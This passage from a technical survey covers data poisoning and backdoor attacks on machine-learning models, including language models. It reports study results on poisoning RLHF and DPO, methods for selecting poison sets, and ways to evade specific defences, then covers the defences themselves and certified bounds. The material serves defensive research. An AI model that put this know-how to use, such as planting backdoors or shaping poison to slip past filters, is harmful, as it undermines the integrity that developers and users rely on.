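Rando and Tramèr also hypothesise that RLHF tolerates poisoned labels because it already has to tolerate disagreement among honest annotators. They could lower the required share to 3% by running reinforcement learning for two epochs, which produced a weaker backdoor, or by poisoning only prompts about one harmful topic, which produced a backdoor that worked poorly on other topics. Reinforcement learning made the backdoor harder to plant but also helped it extend to new topics, which it did not do after supervised fine-tuning alone on the same poisoned data.

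Other ways of using preferences, such as DPO, give the attacker a shorter route because the poison doesn't have to pass through a reward model. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) reports that poisoning 0.5% of the data was enough to backdoor DPO-trained models when the attacker selected the comparisons using a score taken from DPO. Attacks without a trigger needed 25%, even with this selection. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), the attacker poisoned both the reward model's data and the supervised fine-tuning data, with the narrower aim of making the model mention a chosen entity in a favourable or unfavourable way. That attack succeeded more than 95% of the time in many experiments.

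### Model size

Wan and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to an attack meant to make negative texts look positive, but less vulnerable to one meant to break every task. In the first attack, the 3-billion-parameter model made over twice as many mistakes as the 770-million-parameter one. In the second, the smallest model lost 36.9 points and the 11-billion-parameter one lost 25.0.

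Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, ran a larger comparison with 24 open-weight models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from eight series including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. They fine-tuned each model for five epochs on 5,000 examples, of which 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% (at most 100 examples) were poisoned. After every epoch, they scored the harmful behaviour from 0 to 1 and subtracted the model's pre-fine-tuning score. They estimated how this change depended on the logarithm of model size within each series.

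| Behaviour in the poisoned examples | Coefficient on log size after five epochs | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Hostility towards one politician | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Writing insecure code when a trigger is present | 0.024 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times as large gained about 0.15 more on the first score, 0.09 on the second and 0.06 on the third. Only the third behaviour is a backdoor, and its trend could plausibly be due to chance. The trend for harmful requests was already significant after one epoch, which supports the claim that larger models pick up this behaviour faster. But part of that trend may reflect ability, because specific and convincing answers also raise the score, and larger models are better at writing them.

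In the Gemma 2 series, larger models were less affected, contrary to the overall trend. When the researchers excluded this series, the tendency for larger models to be more affected was significant for all three behaviours after nearly every epoch, but they chose to exclude it after seeing the results. They suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 model may be unusually vulnerable, rather than the larger ones unusually robust.

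Other experiments have also given mixed results on the effect of model size. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) poisoned the preference data of 22 models and found that the effect of size varied between model families. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), a simple trigger worked reliably in a model with 0.5 billion parameters but much less well at 1.5 billion, while optimised triggers succeeded every time at all the sizes tested. The training method can matter too. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce an attack on agents using smaller models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The original attack had used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, on models with 6 billion parameters or more. LoRA failed to plant the backdoor in the smaller models, but training all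 the parameters succeeded in every one of them when half the examples were poisoned.

Larger models may be easier to defend when the poison is in the pretraining data and the fine-tuning data is clean. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, poisoned pretraining text made models favour one entity over another. After instruction tuning, about 40% of this effect remained in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion.

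The evidence suggests that larger models tend to learn harmful behaviour faster from a fixed number of fine-tuning examples, though there are exceptions that nobody has fully explained. The evidence is weaker for backdoors than for simple compliance with harmful requests.

### Choosing a set of poisoned examples

Bowen and colleagues varied the number of poisoned examples but not which ones the models received, and Souly and colleagues chose theirs at random. Random selection can hide how much attack success depends on which examples are poisoned. To measure this, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, changed only which prompts received the trigger and kept the model, clean data, trigger, target behaviour and number of poisoned examples fixed. Across three backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, attack success rates ranged from 3% to 80%.

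One backdoor made the model refuse harmless requests, another made it output a destructive command, and the third made it agree to harmful requests. In the smaller version of the experiment, the attacker picked two to five examples from a pool of 800 or 900. There are about 27 billion ways to choose four examples from 900, and testing each choice requires fine-tuning a model.

The obvious shortcut is to estimate each example's effect separately, for instance with influence functions, and take the top few. Muhamed and colleagues show what this leaves out by writing the success of a set as

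$$\text{success}(S) = c + \sum_{i \in S} a_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} b_{ij} + \cdots$$

Here $c$ is a constant, the first sum adds up the separate effects of the examples in the set $S$, and the second corrects for how each pair works together. Two examples are redundant if $b_{ij}$ is negative, because together they achieve less than the sum of their separate effects, and complementary if it is positive. Individual scores estimate only the $a_i$, so even better scores cannot be used to tell whether two examples are redundant or complementary.

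The examples used to plant the refusal backdoor interacted strongly. Muhamed and colleagues built one set by repeatedly adding whichever example helped most in combination with those already chosen. The backdoor's success rate was 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. The four examples that did best individually reached only 49% together, and four copies of the best one reached 0%.

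Their method, SAILS, learns to score whole sets:

1. Draw 500 sets at random, fine-tune the model on each, and measure how readily it produces the target behaviour.
2. Train a small language model to predict that measurement from the text of all the examples in a set.
3. Use this scorer to rank 500,000 new sets, which requires no fine-tuning.
4. Fine-tune the model on ten of them, eight from the top of the ranking and two at random.
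5. Add the results to the scorer's training data and repeat from step 3. At the end, keep the set with the best measured result.

The scorer can be wrong about many sets as long as one strong set reaches the shortlist. Suppose the best set would succeed 80% of the time, but the scorer predicts 70%, so the set misses the shortlist. Every shortlisted set then has a predicted success rate of at least 70%. If the scorer overrates one of these by only 3 points, that set succeeds at least 67% of the time, and the trial run will find it.

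SAILS beat the strongest influence methods by 30 percentage points on average, but it used 1,500 trial runs compared with their ten. In the next table, every method uses 1,500 runs.

| Method | Refusal | Command | Compliance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average random set | 4% | 39% | 28% | 24% |
| Best of 1,500 random sets | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| Best of the 1,500 sets ranked highest by influence | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
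| SAILS | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |

With equal compute, SAILS has a 21-point advantage, and the influence method does no better on average than random search. A larger search can also make selection by individual scores less effective. On a smaller model, enlarging the pool from 900 to 50,000 examples raised the influence scores of the chosen sets but lowered their success rate from 36% to 16%, while the success rate of SAILS rose from 60% to 68%.

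An evaluation that samples poison at random therefore estimates the success of an average attack, and a developer who treats that estimate as the worst case may badly underestimate the risk. For the refusal backdoor, the developer would estimate a risk of 4% from the average random set. The gap between the average and worst case is probably smaller with larger poison budgets, because Muhamed and colleagues chose the smallest budgets at which the attack had some success, where the choice of examples can matter most.

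### What the attacker must know and pay

A small trial run took about three minutes on one high-end GPU, so 1,500 of them take 75 hours. Muhamed and colleagues estimate that a practical search costs roughly $75 to $150. A full-scale run took about 40 minutes, but the attacker needs few of them. Using about ten full-scale trials and a scorer trained only on small runs, SAILS reached 80%, 69% and 58% on the three backdoors, compared with 48%, 43% and 56% for the best influence-based selection.

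Attackers are limited more by what they know about the victim's training than by money. Each trial has to imitate that training, so the attacker needs the same model, similar clean data and similar settings. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the training procedure. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's parameters. Muhamed and colleagues attacked Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, through a fine-tuning service. Using two poisoned examples among 200 clean ones, they found a set in 200 trials that succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 46% for the best of 200 random sets. However, they chose the clean data and ran the training themselves.

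An attacker who selects a set for the wrong model loses much of the benefit. When the researchers tried sets selected using Llama 3 on nine other models, those sets beat the best of ten random ones on six models for refusal and compliance, and on four for the command. Changing the data can also remove the benefit. Doubling the clean data reduced the success rate to 0% when each training step used the whole dataset, but with the more usual small batches some runs still reached 71%.

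A company that fine-tunes a public model on a public instruction collection is the most exposed, since an outsider can copy most of its set-up. The company has all the access the search requires, so it can run the search before release to find out how much harm a few well-chosen examples could do. Muhamed and colleagues did not test their sets against defences or try the method on pretraining or preference data.

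## Finding poisoned data and repairing poisoned models

A company that worries about poisoning can remove suspicious examples before training, change the training procedure so that poison has less effect, or inspect and repair the finished model. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides defences the same way. Which of these defences the company can use depends on what it has access to.

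| When the defence acts | What it does | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Removes suspicious examples | The training data, and often a preliminary model or some examples checked by hand |
| During training | Drops examples whose effect on the model is unusual | The training data and control of the training procedure |
| After training | Looks for a trigger, removes parts of the network or trains it further | Usually the model's parameters and a small set of trusted clean examples |

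Trusted clean examples are surprisingly hard to get. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had altered content and correct labels. In the same research, a single poisoned image in a trusted set of 100 made one detector perform worse than guessing.

### Removing outliers

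Poison that closely resembles clean data should do little harm, so an obvious defence is to remove the most unusual examples. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied five filters of this kind. Each gives every example a score and removes those with the highest scores. The scores are:

- the distance from the example to the average of its class
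- the same distance, measured only along the line between the two class averages
- the example's loss under a model trained on all the data, including the poison
- the size of the part of the example that lies outside the few directions in which most of the data vary
- the distance to the example's fifth-nearest neighbour.

None of the existing attacks that Koh and colleagues tried could get past these filters. They then designed attacks that could, using two ideas.

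**Clustering the poison.** Suppose the clean points lie about 0.1 apart and a single poisoned point lies more than 2 units from all of them. Its fifth-nearest neighbour is then more than 2 units away, so the nearest-neighbour filter removes it. If the attacker instead puts six poisoned points in the same place, each has five neighbours at distance zero, and the filter ranks them among the most ordinary points in the dataset. Koh and colleagues prove that, against two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, poison at just two distinct positions can do as much damage as poison spread over many. It is also quicker to design because the attacker optimises only two positions.

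**Optimising within the filter's limits.** A few per cent of poison hardly moves the class averages, so clustering the poison doesn't help against a filter based on them. But because the averages are stable, the attacker can work out roughly where the filter's limit will lie and look for the most damaging point inside it. In the earlier regression example, poison placed right at the limit still did a lot of damage.

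The loss filter is harder for the attacker to evade because its scores depend on the model that the poison produces. Koh and colleagues dealt with this by choosing the bad parameters first, as gradient cancelling later did for neural networks. They found candidate parameters by training on the clean data plus test examples with flipped labels. They then looked for poison that cancels the clean gradient at those parameters and has low loss there. If the attack works, the poisoned model fits the poison well, so a filter that removes badly fitted examples leaves the poison in place.

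With 3% poison, these attacks raised a linear classifier's error from 3% to 24% on a set of spam emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. The filters removed 5% of each class, which would have removed all the poison if it had received the highest scores. The attack that starts by choosing parameters took 27 seconds to reach 17% error on the spam data, while one based on influence functions took 286 minutes.

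These attackers knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's whole procedure, and they attacked only linear models. The filters were fully automatic, and a person reading the poisoned emails might have found them strange. A penalty on large weights made a rare backdoor harder to plant in the two-feature classifier, but Koh and colleagues warn that a stronger penalty could make the damage from their attacks worse, because the model was less able to fit the few poisoned points.

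### Spectral signatures

A filter that compares raw pixels has little chance of finding a small sticker, because photographs differ from one another in so many larger ways. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked at a network's learned features instead. The trigger alone is enough to predict the target label, so training tends to amplify it. Their method has six steps:

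1. Train a network on the whole dataset, including any poison.
2. For each class, collect the features $f(x_i)$ that a late layer computes for every image with that label.
3. Subtract the average feature vector of the class, $\bar f$, from each of them.
4. Find the direction $v$, of length 1, in which the resulting vectors vary most. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that contains them.
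5. Give each image the score $\big((f(x_i) - \bar f)\cdot v\big)^2$.
6. Remove the images with the highest scores from every class and train a new network on the rest.

The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the method removes 1.5 times that many from each class.

To see why $v$ tends to point at the poison, suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the images in a class are poisoned. Let $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$ be the covariance matrices of the clean and poisoned features, and $\Delta$ the difference between their averages. The covariance of the whole class is

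$$(1-\varepsilon)\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta\Delta^\top$$

The last term adds variance only in the direction of $\Delta$. If both groups have a variance of 1 in every direction, 5% of the class is poisoned, and the averages are 10 units apart, the poison adds $0.05 \times 0.95 \times 100 = 4.75$ to the variance along $\Delta$, bringing it to 5.75. The variance is still 1 in every direction perpendicular to $\Delta$, so $v$ points along $\Delta$. The average score is about 1.25 for clean images and 91 for poisoned ones.

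If the averages are only 2 units apart, the poison adds just 0.19. Any unrelated direction in which the clean images have a variance of 1.2 instead of 1 then becomes the top direction, and the scores rank the images by something innocent, such as the lighting. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if

$$\|\Delta\|^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the largest variance of either group in any direction. This requires a distance of about $11\sigma$ when 5% of the class is poisoned and about $24\sigma$ when 1% is. The method may work at smaller distances, as in the example, but the proof doesn't cover them.

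Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. They took images from one class, added a small mark and labelled them as another class.

| Poison | Images added | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after | Same test on a clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplanes labelled "bird" | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Airplanes labelled "bird" | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
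| Cars labelled "cat" | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cars labelled "cat" | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Horses labelled "deer" | 250 | 99.3% | 0 | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The method missed more of the poison when the backdoor was weak, but the images it missed were too few to keep the backdoor working. With a limit of 250, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, and at least 3,500 of these 3,750 images are clean. Accuracy on ordinary images still stayed at about 92 to 93%. The method also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into one more varied class. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) has since applied it to models of program code.

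Spectral signatures cannot reveal poisoned images when their features overlap with those of clean images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), which introduced the attack that keeps the trigger out of the training set, tested the method on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The method could flag 135 images and was applied to the correct class, but for most pairs of classes it found none of the poisoned images.

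It can also fail against visible triggers. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested their own version of the method on CIFAR-10 attacks that used wrong labels. In one attack, which poisoned 1.5% of the dataset, the network correctly classified only 19.9% of images with the trigger before cleaning and 31.0% after. By the formula above, the poison should have been easier to find at a rate of 5%, but cleaning then raised the figure only from 12.9% to 13.6%. The networks and triggers differed from those of Tran and colleagues, so it is unclear why the results differ.

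### Dropping isolated gradients

Targeted clean-label attacks have no trigger for training to amplify. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) presents EPIC, a defence designed mainly for these attacks. EPIC compares the gradients of the training examples.

The researchers first looked for the smallest part of the poison that was enough for an attack to succeed. When gradient matching produced 500 poisoned images for a network trained from scratch, about 8% of them were enough, and the attack failed without them. Small pixel changes can apparently bring only a few images close to the very high-dimensional gradient that the attacker wants to imitate. With frozen features, about 90% of the images mattered.

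Those few images start as different photographs, and during training their gradients move away from their own class and towards the target's. They take different routes, so for a while they have few neighbours of any kind. EPIC uses this period:

1. Train normally for a few epochs.
2. In each class, choose a set of medoids, which are central examples selected so that every other example has a similar gradient to at least one of them.
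3. Assign every example to the nearest medoid in its class.
4. Drop each medoid that has no other example assigned to it, and repeat the procedure as training continues.

The defender needs no clean examples and no knowledge of the target, but has to control training. Yang and colleagues also tried dropping the examples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence, but this removed more clean images and missed many of the effective poisons.

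### Starting from a few known poisons

SAGE removes poison before training, like a filter, but it starts from a handful of examples that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. Han and colleagues used 22 of them on CIFAR-10: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. So few examples would be useless for training an ordinary detector, so SAGE trains a feature extractor on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, and then only compares images. Its score for image $i$ is

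$$\frac{\sum_{j} e^{\tau\, \text{sim}(i,j)}\, v_j}{\sum_{j} e^{\tau\, \text{sim}(i,j)}}$$

where $j$ runs over the verified images, $v_j$ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of two images' features, and $\tau$ sets how much the most similar images dominate. SAGE removes every image that scores at least 0.5.

For example, if $\tau = 10$ and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both verified poisons and 0.6 to all 20 clean images, each poison has about 20 times the weight of a clean image, and the score is 0.67. If the similarity to the poisons were 0.8, the score would be 0.42 and the image would stay in the dataset.

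Han and colleagues compared SAGE with EPIC and other defences. The table gives the results for gradient matching with 500 poisoned images, at three limits on pixel changes.

| | No defence | SAGE | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 75–100% | 0–5% | 5–10% |
| Images removed, of 50,000 | 0 | 827–897 | 19,405–20,174 |
| Poisoned images among them | 0 | 480–496 | 57–60 |
| Clean accuracy | 94.9% | 89.8–90.3% | 87.9–88.1% |

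Each attack success rate comes from 20 trials, so 5% is a single success. EPIC removed about 40% of the dataset but only 12% of the poison, so the poisoned share of the remaining data rose. The attack still mostly failed, as one would expect if only a few of the poisoned images matter.

SAGE removed fewer than 900 images, but accuracy fell by about five percentage points. Removing those images probably doesn't explain most of the drop. Deep k-NN, a filter that removes images whose label differs from those of their neighbours, removed fewer than 250 images in the same tests and ended with about the same accuracy as SAGE.

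SAGE reduced the success rate of feature collision and Bullseye Polytope to 0% in every CIFAR-10 test. On Tiny ImageNet it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but Bullseye Polytope's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%. SAGE was weaker against four clean-label backdoor attacks, whose success rates fell from 90–94% to 13–46%. A rival method, FLARE, reduced these rates to 5–10%, but the resulting networks classified only about half of ordinary images correctly.

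Somebody has to find the first two poisoned images, and the annotators' results suggest this is difficult. SAGE therefore seems best suited to a company that already has evidence of an attack, for example from an incident investigation, and wants to find the remaining poisoned images.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't examine its training data. Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, searches the model for a backdoor instead. It relies on the shortcut that a backdoor creates to the target label. Making a clean model label an arbitrary road sign "speed limit" requires changing much of the image, but a backdoored model needs only a change the size of the sticker that triggers it.

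For each label $t$, the method looks for a pattern $r$ and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot r),\, t\big) + \lambda\|m\|_1$$

over a set of clean images $x_i$, where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The first term is small when the pattern makes the model answer $t$ on every image, and the second when the mask covers little of the image. The defender then compares the masks for all the labels. If most labels need a mask of around 100 pixels and "speed limit" needs 12, the model probably has a backdoor, and the small pattern is an estimate of its trigger.

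The defender can now add this pattern to clean images, keep their correct labels and train the model on them. The two-feature classifier shows how much knowing the trigger helps. Suppose its weight on the sticker is $w = 3$, so the backdoor works until $w$ falls below 2. Clean signs don't affect $w$, so fine-tuning on them alone never removes the backdoor. Adding a penalty on large weights with $\lambda = 0.001$ would remove it, but only after about 400 steps at a learning rate of 1. If a tenth of the images are stop signs with the sticker and the correct label, fine-tuning removes it in about 16 steps, even without the penalty.

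Neural Cleanse needs the model's parameters and, according to Han and colleagues, a set of 1,000 clean examples. It also depends on the trigger being small, because a faint pattern over the whole image or a slight warp doesn't produce an unusually small mask.

### Pruning and fine-tuning

A defender can prune a network without finding the trigger. Gu and colleagues had found parts of their networks that responded only to the trigger, so the defender can run clean images through the network and delete the neurons that stay inactive. In the two-feature classifier, this amounts to setting $w$ to zero, because the sticker never appears in the clean data. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) combines pruning with fine-tuning on clean data. Fine-tuning restores some of the accuracy lost in pruning and can also change neurons used for both the backdoor and ordinary recognition.

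The main weakness of pruning is that some neurons serve both the backdoor and the model's normal task, so deleting them also damages the model. An attacker who trains the model can deliberately create this overlap. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes theoretical backdoors that such an attacker could use to leave a model looking exactly like an honestly trained one to anyone without a secret key. The attacker can plant them even under a supervised training procedure by manipulating its random numbers. An outsider who only contributes data doesn't control those numbers, so this result does not extend directly to data poisoning.

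### Backdoors that outlast safety training

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) reported early evidence in *Sleeper Agents* (unrelated to the image attack called Sleeper Agent) that safety training may not remove backdoors from language models. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave a later one. The planted behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them. It was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to respond more precisely to its trigger, which made the backdoor harder to find.

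Hubinger and colleagues planted these behaviours by controlling the whole fine-tuning process, which an outsider who can poison only a little of the data could not do. Their result therefore concerns how well safety training removes a firmly established backdoor. Hu and colleagues later poisoned pretraining data, which is closer to an outsider's attack, and some of those backdoors also survived clean post-training.

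A developer who knows or guesses the planted behaviour has a better chance of removing it. Souly and colleagues almost eliminated their language-switching backdoor by fine-tuning on examples that directly opposed it. Much recent work on language models is therefore about discovering what an attacker has planted.

Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, consider poison with no trigger phrase, where an ordinary kind of task, such as writing a short poem, sets off the behaviour. The poisoned model inserts the attacker's chosen name or sentence into its answers. Their method compares the fine-tuned model with the base model it came from:

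1. Give both models prompts from 141 kinds of task and measure how much their probabilities for the next token differ. Keep the three tasks with the largest differences.
2. Sample answers from both models on these tasks, and look for words or phrases that appear in the fine-tuned model's answers but never in the base model's or the prompt.
3. Report poisoning if one such phrase occurs in at least 60% of the answers to a task.

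Benign fine-tuning also changes a model's probabilities, so the first step alone would raise too many false alarms. The auditor needs only the two models' answers and their probabilities for the most likely tokens, not the training data or parameters. Reading the models' internal states did not locate the poisoned task any better.

Sun and colleagues tested 216 poisoned models from the Llama and Qwen families, each fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. They report that detection was effective across a range of settings, with few false alarms, and was closely related to the attack's success. An attack that succeeds on fewer than 60% of answers should usually escape detection. The audit also depends on a trustworthy base model and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. If the attacker poisoned the pretraining data, both models may produce the same phrase,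 and the comparison will cancel it out.

### A trigger is a feature like any other

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no method can detect backdoors in general. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures and left the labels alone. Adding a hat to a picture from another class then made a network trained on this data more likely to classify it as a cat, so the hat worked as a trigger. But the same training pictures could have come from owners who like to photograph their cats in hats. A detector that examines only the dataset must return the same result whether the hats came from an attacker or from the owners.

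Some triggers work even on networks that were never poisoned. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make such a network predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers to a CIFAR-10 picture makes "deer" more likely. A detector that flags everything that behaves like a trigger would therefore also flag features the network uses legitimately.

It follows that a detector has to assume something about the clean data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g(k)$ be the network's average margin in favour of the given label, on examples with a certain feature, when the training set contains $k$ other examples with that feature. The strength of the feature is

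$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

or how much one more example helps. A successful backdoor raises $g$ from a low value to a high one using few examples, so its strength must be large at some $k$.

The researchers trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 to estimate the feature's strength without knowing what the feature was. They used these networks to estimate a weight for every pair of images, which measures how much training on one image improves the network's output on the other. These weights are large between poisoned images, so the method looks for a group of images with unusually large weights between its members. Finding the best group exactly is NP-hard, so the researchers ran many approximate searches and removed the 10% of images that appeared most often in the results.

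In one of eight experiments, the assumption failed because the backdoor was too successful. With 5% of the images poisoned, half the dataset already contained enough poison that one more example made no difference, and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random subsets of 30% of the dataset instead restored the signal. After cleaning, the networks in all eight experiments correctly classified 83% to 85% of images with the trigger, while their clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

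An older defence by Jin and colleagues did slightly better in six of the experiments and presumably needs far fewer than 100,000 networks. But in one clean-label experiment it reached only 71.3%, compared with 84.7% for the new method. The defence assumes that poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones. Correctly labelled poison can violate this assumption because it can help a network recognise clean examples of the same class.

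Khaddaj and colleagues defend their assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data by pointing out that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to prefer removing the weaker one. That is a reasonable way to define the problem, but it doesn't protect a company whose attacker uses the second-strongest feature. In that case, the method would remove useful clean images and leave the backdoor in place.

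### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack is designed to break the assumption behind a particular defence.

| Assumption | Defence | How an attacker can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean features lie apart | Spectral signatures | Make the features overlap |
| The trigger is small | Neural Cleanse | Use a large trigger that looks natural, such as a hat |
| Poison doesn't help on clean data | Jin and colleagues' filter | Use correctly labelled poison |
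| Poisoned examples resemble the verified ones | SAGE | Make the poisoned examples more varied |

Partition-and-vote defences, which the next section covers, do not depend on what the poison looks like, but they assume that the amount is limited.

Evading a detector usually makes an attack less effective. An attacker who adds the detector's limits to the optimisation problem has fewer points to choose from, and the best remaining point may do less damage. Han and colleagues suggest that more varied poison may also be less effective. The loss has to be measured for each defence, and they have not yet tested SAGE against an attack designed to evade it. Combining filters doesn't necessarily weaken attacks enough, since Koh and colleagues' attacks got past all five of their filters.

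One advantage for the defender in the offline setting is that the attacker can prepare only for defences that already exist or are easy to foresee. The defender can keep some details secret, such as which examples an expert has verified. A company that keeps its training data can also search it again when a better detector appears.

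## Provable limits on the damage

An attacker who studies a filter can often design poison that gets past it. A certificate avoids this problem because it is a proof that covers every attack within a stated budget, including ones nobody has invented yet. Some certificates apply to a single prediction. For example, a company might prove that its classifier would still call a particular photograph a stop sign if an attacker had added any 40 images to the training set. The largest number of changes for which such a proof holds is the prediction's certified radius. Other certificates limit the average loss or error over all test inputs, without identifying which inputs the model might get wrong.

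A certified prediction can still be wrong, since the proof shows only that poison within the budget can't change it. The proof doesn't cover poison beyond that budget, so the company needs some reason to think the attacker can't exceed it.

### How much error malicious examples can force

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner whose training examples each have a probability $\beta$ of coming from an attacker. The learner must achieve an error below $\varepsilon$ on both positive and negative examples. Kearns and Li prove that no algorithm can guarantee this once

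$$\beta \geq \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For an error below 10%, the limit is 1/11, or about 9.1% poison.

The proof describes two situations that produce identical training data. Suppose a spam filter has to classify four kinds of message. Lottery scams are always spam and personal letters are always legitimate. In one situation newsletters are spam and receipts are legitimate, and in the other it is the reverse. The learner isn't given any information about which situation applies.

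| Training messages | Number | If newsletters are spam | If receipts are spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scams labelled "spam" | 90 | Genuine | Genuine |
| Newsletters labelled "spam" | 10 | Genuine | Poison |
| Receipts labelled "spam" | 10 | Poison | Genuine |
| Letters labelled "legitimate" | 90 | Genuine | Genuine |
| Newsletters labelled "legitimate" | 10 | Poison | Genuine |
| Receipts labelled "legitimate" | 10 | Genuine | Poison |

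In both cases, 20 of the 220 messages are poison, or 1/11. Whatever the filter does with newsletters and receipts, in at least one of the two cases it misclassifies 10% of spam or 10% of legitimate mail. Collecting more data doesn't help, because it multiplies every row by the same factor. The attacker follows a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the learner's behaviour, so the argument also applies in the offline setting.

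The theorem is distribution-free, so the guarantee has to hold however common each kind of message is. The proof can therefore set the disputed messages at exactly 10% of each class. If the company knew that newsletters and receipts made up only 1% of its mail, confusing them would cause far fewer errors. If it knew from another source that receipts are legitimate, it could ignore the poison altogether.

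Kearns and Li also prove that, for a finite class of classifiers, a learner with enough examples can achieve an error below $\varepsilon$ if $\beta < \varepsilon/4$, by choosing a classifier that makes close to the fewest training errors. With 1% poison, no algorithm can guarantee an error below about 1%, but an exhaustive search can guarantee one slightly above 4%, though it may be far too slow to be practical. Random labelling mistakes do much less harm, and for some classes a learner can still succeed when almost half the labels are wrong.

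Learning also takes more data as the poisoning rate $\beta$ approaches the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that when $\beta$ is below the limit by $\Delta$, the learner needs on the order of $\varepsilon/\Delta^2 + d/\Delta$ examples, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first term is 1,000 when $\Delta = 0.01$ and 100,000 when $\Delta = 0.001$.

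### Bounding what a filter lets through

Kearns and Li's theorem covers all learning problems, so it can greatly overstate the possible damage for a particular dataset. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) calculated bounds for individual datasets. In its analysis, the defender removes every example outside a feasible set $\mathcal{F}$, such as all points within a certain distance of their class average, then trains a linear classifier on the rest.

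Finding the most damaging poison inside $\mathcal{F}$ is a bilevel problem, because the attacker and the learner care about different losses. Steinhardt and colleagues replace the attacker's objective with a larger quantity that is easier to analyse. If the dataset is big enough, the loss on new inputs is close to the average loss on the clean training data. Losses are never negative, so adding the loss on the poison can only make the total bigger. The worst-case test loss is therefore at most about

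$$\max_{D_p \subseteq \mathcal{F}}\; \min_\theta\; \frac{1}{|D|}\left[\sum_{(x,y)\in D} L(f_\theta(x),y) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} L(f_\theta(x),y)\right]$$

The attacker now maximises the same quantity that the learner minimises, which makes this a minimax problem. For any fixed parameters $\theta$, the most harmful poison consists of copies of the single point in $\mathcal{F}$ with the highest loss. If the attacker adds $\alpha$ poisoned examples per clean one, every choice of $\theta$ gives a valid upper bound:

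$$(\text{average loss on } D) + \alpha \max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{F}} L(f_\theta(x),y)$$

The algorithm searches for the $\theta$ that minimises this bound. At each step it finds the worst point for the current $\theta$ and adjusts $\theta$ to fit that point better. The points it finds form an actual attack, so the defender can compare the bound with damage an attacker could do.

In the earlier regression example, with ten clean points, one poisoned point and squared error as the loss, the smallest bound is 0.84, at $\theta \approx 0.37$. The worst attack causes a squared error of 0.40 on the clean points. The bound is about twice as large because it also includes the model's loss on the poison, so it is tighter when the model can fit the poison well.

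The experiments combined the two filters from the previous section that measure distance from the class averages. The table shows the highest test error that any of the attacks caused.

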